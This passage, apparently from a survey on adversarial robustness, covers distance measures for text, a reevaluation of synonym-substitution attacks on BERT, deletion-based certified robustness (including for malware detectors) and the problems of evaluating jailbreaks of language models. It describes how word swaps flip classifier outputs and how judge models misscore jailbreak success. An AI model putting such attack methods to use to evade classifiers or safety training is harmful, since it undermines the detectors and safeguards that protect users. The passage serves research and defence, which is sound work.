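| ConvNeXt-base, ℓ∞ adversarial training | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% |

ConvNeXt-V2-large has no measured ℓ∞ robustness, yet its average is almost twice that of the ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50. It is also larger, newer and trained on more data, so the comparison does not show that ℓ∞ training is useless. Among the three ResNet-50s, both kinds of adversarial training helped, ℓ2 more than ℓ∞.

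The average measures accuracy against an attacker who picks one of the eight methods at random. ConvNeXt-V2-large kept 39.1% accuracy under elastic warping but 0.0% under the JPEG attack, so an attacker who could choose would use the JPEG attack. The attacks also remain unforeseen only if developers do not train on them. The benchmark's rules prohibit such training but cannot prevent it now that the code is public.

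## What a minimum change means for text

Even the smallest possible change to a text can reverse its meaning. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "He likes cat", which becomes "He hates cat" when one word changes. If the correct label depends on how he feels about the cat, a classifier that keeps its answer under every one-word change must be wrong on one of the two sentences. Pictures usually have a range of changes too small to affect what people see, but a short text may have no such range.

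The ℓp norms also don't suit text, because a text is a sequence of discrete tokens, which may be words, parts of words, characters or bytes. A pixel value can change by 0.01, but no token lies a hundredth of the way from "likes" to "hates". The norms also require two lists of equal length, so they cannot compare a sentence with a version that has one more word. Padding the shorter version hardly helps, because a word inserted at the start shifts every later word by one position.

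### Words, edits and embeddings

Researchers use three main substitutes. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, a doctoral thesis, lists them with typical budgets:

- Hamming distance counts the positions at which two texts of equal length have different tokens. It is the ℓ0 measure applied to words, and budgets run from 1 to 5.
- Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Budgets run from 1 to 10.
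- Embedding distance compares numerical representations of the texts, called embeddings, which a neural network computes. Budgets run from 0.05 to 0.2.

If E(x) is the embedding of text x, the third distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings:

$$d_S(x,x')=1-\frac{E(x)\cdot E(x')}{\|E(x)\|_2\,\|E(x')\|_2}$$

The first two distances ignore meaning, as four invented variations on "the film was good" show:

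| Altered sentence | Hamming distance | Edit distance | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| the film was bad | 1 | 1 | reversed |
| the film was not good | undefined | 1 | reversed |
| overall the film was good | undefined | 1 | kept |
| I enjoyed this movie | 4 | 4 | kept |

No limit on edits can allow the last sentence and exclude the first two. Embeddings are meant to solve this by placing texts with similar meanings close together. Like perceptual distances for pictures, embedding distance depends on a network that makes its own errors. Maloyan warns that different embedding models give different distances, so a comparison between classifiers has to use the same embedding model throughout.

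### Synonym attacks and human judgement

Since no single distance is satisfactory, researchers usually impose several limits at once on attacks against text classifiers and report how often the attacks succeed. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) checked whether the limits in two well-known attacks worked as intended. Both attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, replace words with supposed synonyms until the classifier changes its answer. TextFooler replaces words one by one, starting with those that most affect the classifier's answer. GeneticAttack evolves a population of altered texts. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), which introduced GeneticAttack, reported that people still classified the altered texts correctly and found them similar to the originals.

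Morris and colleagues used film reviews, business reviews and single sentences from film reviews. They took 100 successful examples for each combination of attack and dataset, and ten people rated each example from 1 to 5 on how far they agreed that the changes preserved the original meaning. The standard for success was an average of 4 ("agree"). TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70.

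Earlier studies may have reported more favourable results partly because of how they worded the question. They often asked whether two texts were similar, and people tend to say yes when most of the words match, even if the meaning has changed.

A grammar checker found that half of TextFooler's examples and about a third of GeneticAttack's had more errors than the originals. People shown a mix of original sentences and TextFooler's versions correctly told them apart 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

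Morris and colleagues then built a stricter version of TextFooler with the same search procedure. They used further surveys to find the similarity at which people on average agreed that the meaning was unchanged. This was a cosine similarity of 0.9 for a pair of swapped words, compared with TextFooler's limit of 0.5, and 0.98 for whole texts. They also rejected any change that added a grammatical error. The table shows the effect on attacks against BERT, a widely used language network that they had trained for each task. The task in the last two rows is to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

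| Texts | Meaning score, original limits | Meaning score, strict limits | Attack success, original limits | Attack success, strict limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Film-review sentences (MR) | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

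Success fell by 71 to 88 percentage points on the same classifiers. Most of the fall came from the limit on word similarity. Removing only that limit raised success to between 53% and 87%, while removing only the grammar check raised it by less than two points.

Whether a classifier counts as robust on a sentence can depend on which changes the attack is allowed to make. BERT correctly classified the film review sentence "a ho-hum affair, always watchable yet hardly memorable" as negative. TextFooler changed "hardly" to "just", and BERT switched to positive, so under TextFooler's limits the sentence's minimum adversarial distance is at most one word. The strict attack found no permitted change that worked, so BERT counts as robust on this sentence in that attack's results. The strict result is more sensible here, because "just memorable" is arguably praise and BERT may have been right to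 change its answer.

Changing one word can still cause an error under the strict limits. BERT classified "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but as positive when "film" became "films". The meaning is the same, so this is a real error.

The choice of limits affected the results far more than the choice of search method. TextFooler had a higher published success rate than GeneticAttack because it allowed looser synonyms. When Morris and colleagues gave both searches the same limits on the film-review sentences, GeneticAttack's search succeeded slightly more often, with 95.0% against 91.1% under the original limits and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones, though it needed at least 40 times as many queries.

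The low success rates under strict limits don't prove that BERT is robust, since both attacks only swap single words and a paraphrase might still fool it. The limits are also approximate. On average, only five or six of the ten raters chose the same point on the scale, and a dataset can average 4 even if some examples change the meaning. Still, the result casts doubt on common embedding budgets. A similarity of 0.98 is a distance of 0.02, while the budgets that Maloyan lists start at 0.05. The embedding models differ, so this comparison is rough.

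### Certificates in edit distance

RS-Del gives a proven lower bound on the edit distance to an error. It adapts randomised smoothing to sequences by deleting tokens at random instead of adding noise:

1. Delete each token with probability q, independently of the others.
2. Classify what remains.
3. Repeat this many times and return the label with the most votes.

Deletion alone is enough to protect against insertions and substitutions as well. Suppose an attacker replaces r tokens. With probability qʳ, the random deletion removes all r of them, and what remains is the same as if the attacker had done nothing. The base classifier then gives the same vote. Only the other cases, with total probability 1 − qʳ, can produce different votes. If the winning label had a share p of the votes before the attack, it keeps at least p − (1 − qʳ). This stays at or above one half as long as r is no larger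 than the certified radius:

$$r^*=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-p)}{\log q}\right\rfloor$$

The brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. Huang and colleagues prove that the same radius holds for any mixture of insertions, deletions and substitutions. With q = 0.995 and p = 0.9, the radius is 101, so no combination of up to 101 edits can change the smoothed classifier's answer. As in Gaussian smoothing, p is estimated from a sample, so each certificate has a small chance of being false.

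The method was tested on malware detection, where the input is a program file and each token is a byte. Edit distance suits this task better than it suits ordinary prose, because many attacks on malware detectors make one small edit after another, and more edits mean more work for the attacker. The results cover only one collection of Windows programs. The last column is calculated from the formula with p = 1, which gives the largest possible radius.

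| Bytes deleted | Accuracy on unaltered files | Median certified radius | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | – | – |
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 6 |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 138 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 692 |

At a radius of 128 bytes, certified accuracy reached 91%. For comparison, Huang and colleagues also ran a set of rules for YARA, a malware-analysis tool common in industry, on a sample of program files. They found that 83% of the rule matches depended on fewer than 128 bytes, so an attacker could evade most of these rules with fewer than 128 edits.

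The median radii are at or near the largest possible values, so they reflect the deletion rate more than the quality of the detector. On a second collection of files, deleting 99% of the bytes again gave a median of 68, although accuracy was only 86.9%. The radii are also small relative to the files, with 137 bytes typically making up about 0.06% of a file. Huang and colleagues tried six published attacks, and four made changes well beyond the radii that could be certified. Smoothing still lowered the success rate of four of the six.

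*CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to ordinary text, deleting 80% to 95% of the words. The median certified radius was 2 words for news items and film reviews, 6 for emails in a spam filter and 8 for longer news articles. A radius of 2 is plausible for a film review of 231 words, the average length in that dataset. But for the sentence about the ho-hum affair, the classifier would have to give the same answer after "hardly" was changed to "just".

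Radii in Hamming distance and edit distance are not directly comparable, because eight edits of any kind allow far more variations than eight substitutions. *CERT-ED* therefore also counts the texts that each certificate covers. In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) adjust the deletion rate to the length of the text, since longer texts can lose a larger share of their words and remain recognisable. They report that the median number of texts covered rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude. In the *CERT-ED* results, each extra word of radius multiplied the count by roughly a million to ten million, so an increase of 30 orders of magnitude would correspond to only about four or five more words.

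### Why language models are harder to measure

All these methods assume a classifier with a fixed list of labels, but large language models write free text in answer to almost any request. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that adversarial problems for such models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the earlier image problems. Defining the minimum adversarial distance requires a set of allowed changes and a test for errors, and they find no agreement on either.

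Most research on attacks that get around a language model's safety training sets no limit on the input. An image attack needs a limit because replacing a cat with a dog should change the answer. But a rule that a model must never produce harmful content applies to every input, so a text attack has no original to stay close to. Some restriction is still necessary, because getting a model to repeat a harmful passage supplied by the user does not reveal a meaningful weakness. Rando and colleagues know of no clear standard for which inputs should count.

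There is also no formal definition of harmful content. Researchers commonly ask another language model to judge the answers, and many of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. A defence that filters answers with a similar model can score almost perfectly because it makes the same mistakes as the judge. Developers also update commercial models without notice, so a later test may measure a different system.

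Rando and colleagues discuss several objections. One is that the field has moved from toy problems to real ones, and that researchers could still define limited tasks for language models, such as bounded changes to a sentence. Another is that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues reply that these models may have improved against typical attacks but only a little in the worst case, which a minimum distance is meant to measure.

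For scientific work, Rando and colleagues recommend well-defined sub-problems modeled on ℓp perturbations. This would make results comparable, but progress on a toy problem may not carry over to real attacks, as Gilmer and colleagues warned about images in 2018. Rando and colleagues accept that ℓp robustness itself remains unsolved after a decade. They would still start with precise problems, because they think a field that cannot solve those has little hope of solving vague ones.

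### Robustness to changes in a prompt

Maloyan proposes two measures of how much a model's output changes when the prompt changes slightly, neither of which requires a definition of harm. The first is the share of prompts for which the output stays exactly the same under every change within a budget ε. This resembles robust accuracy, but it compares outputs with each other instead of with a correct answer.

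The second measure looks at probabilities. At each step t of an answer, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Let p_t(x) be these probabilities for prompt x, with the model's own answer to x supplied as the text so far. For an altered prompt x′, the same answer is supplied, so that only the prompt differs. The measure averages the difference over the T steps of the answer and takes the worst altered prompt:

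$$R_{\text{stab}}=\mathbb{E}_x\left[1-\max_{d(x,x')\le\varepsilon}\ \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}D_{\text{JS}}\big(p_t(x),\,p_t(x')\big)\right]$$

D_JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical probabilities and 1 for probabilities with no overlap. A score of 1 means that D_JS is 0 for every allowed change, so none of these changes affects the output probabilities.

In a small test on GPT-4o-mini, Maloyan made five harmless changes to each of 20 prompts, such as adding a word or altering the punctuation, all within an edit distance of 2. The full answer stayed the same in only 5% of cases, and the second measure averaged 0.115. Two differently worded answers can both be correct, so these low scores don't show that the model made mistakes. The test also departed from the definition by letting the model write a new answer to each altered prompt. After the first difference in wording,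 the test compared probabilities for unrelated parts of two answers, which probably lowered the score. But trying only five changes can miss the worst one and make the model look more stable than it is.

A narrower task makes errors easier to define. *LPDS* (2026) uses templates that generate many variations of a problem without changing its logic. The template fixes which changes are allowed, and each variation has a correct answer. To find the variations most likely to cause errors, the method compares the model's response with its responses to variations it solved correctly. It measures the difference as an edit distance between the texts or a distance between the network's internal activations, on the expectation that harder variations push the response further from a correct solution path. One experiment covered 100,000 responses from a small Llama model to school mathematics problems.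 Because these distances compare responses, they can guide the search for failures but do not give the smallest change to a problem that causes a failure.
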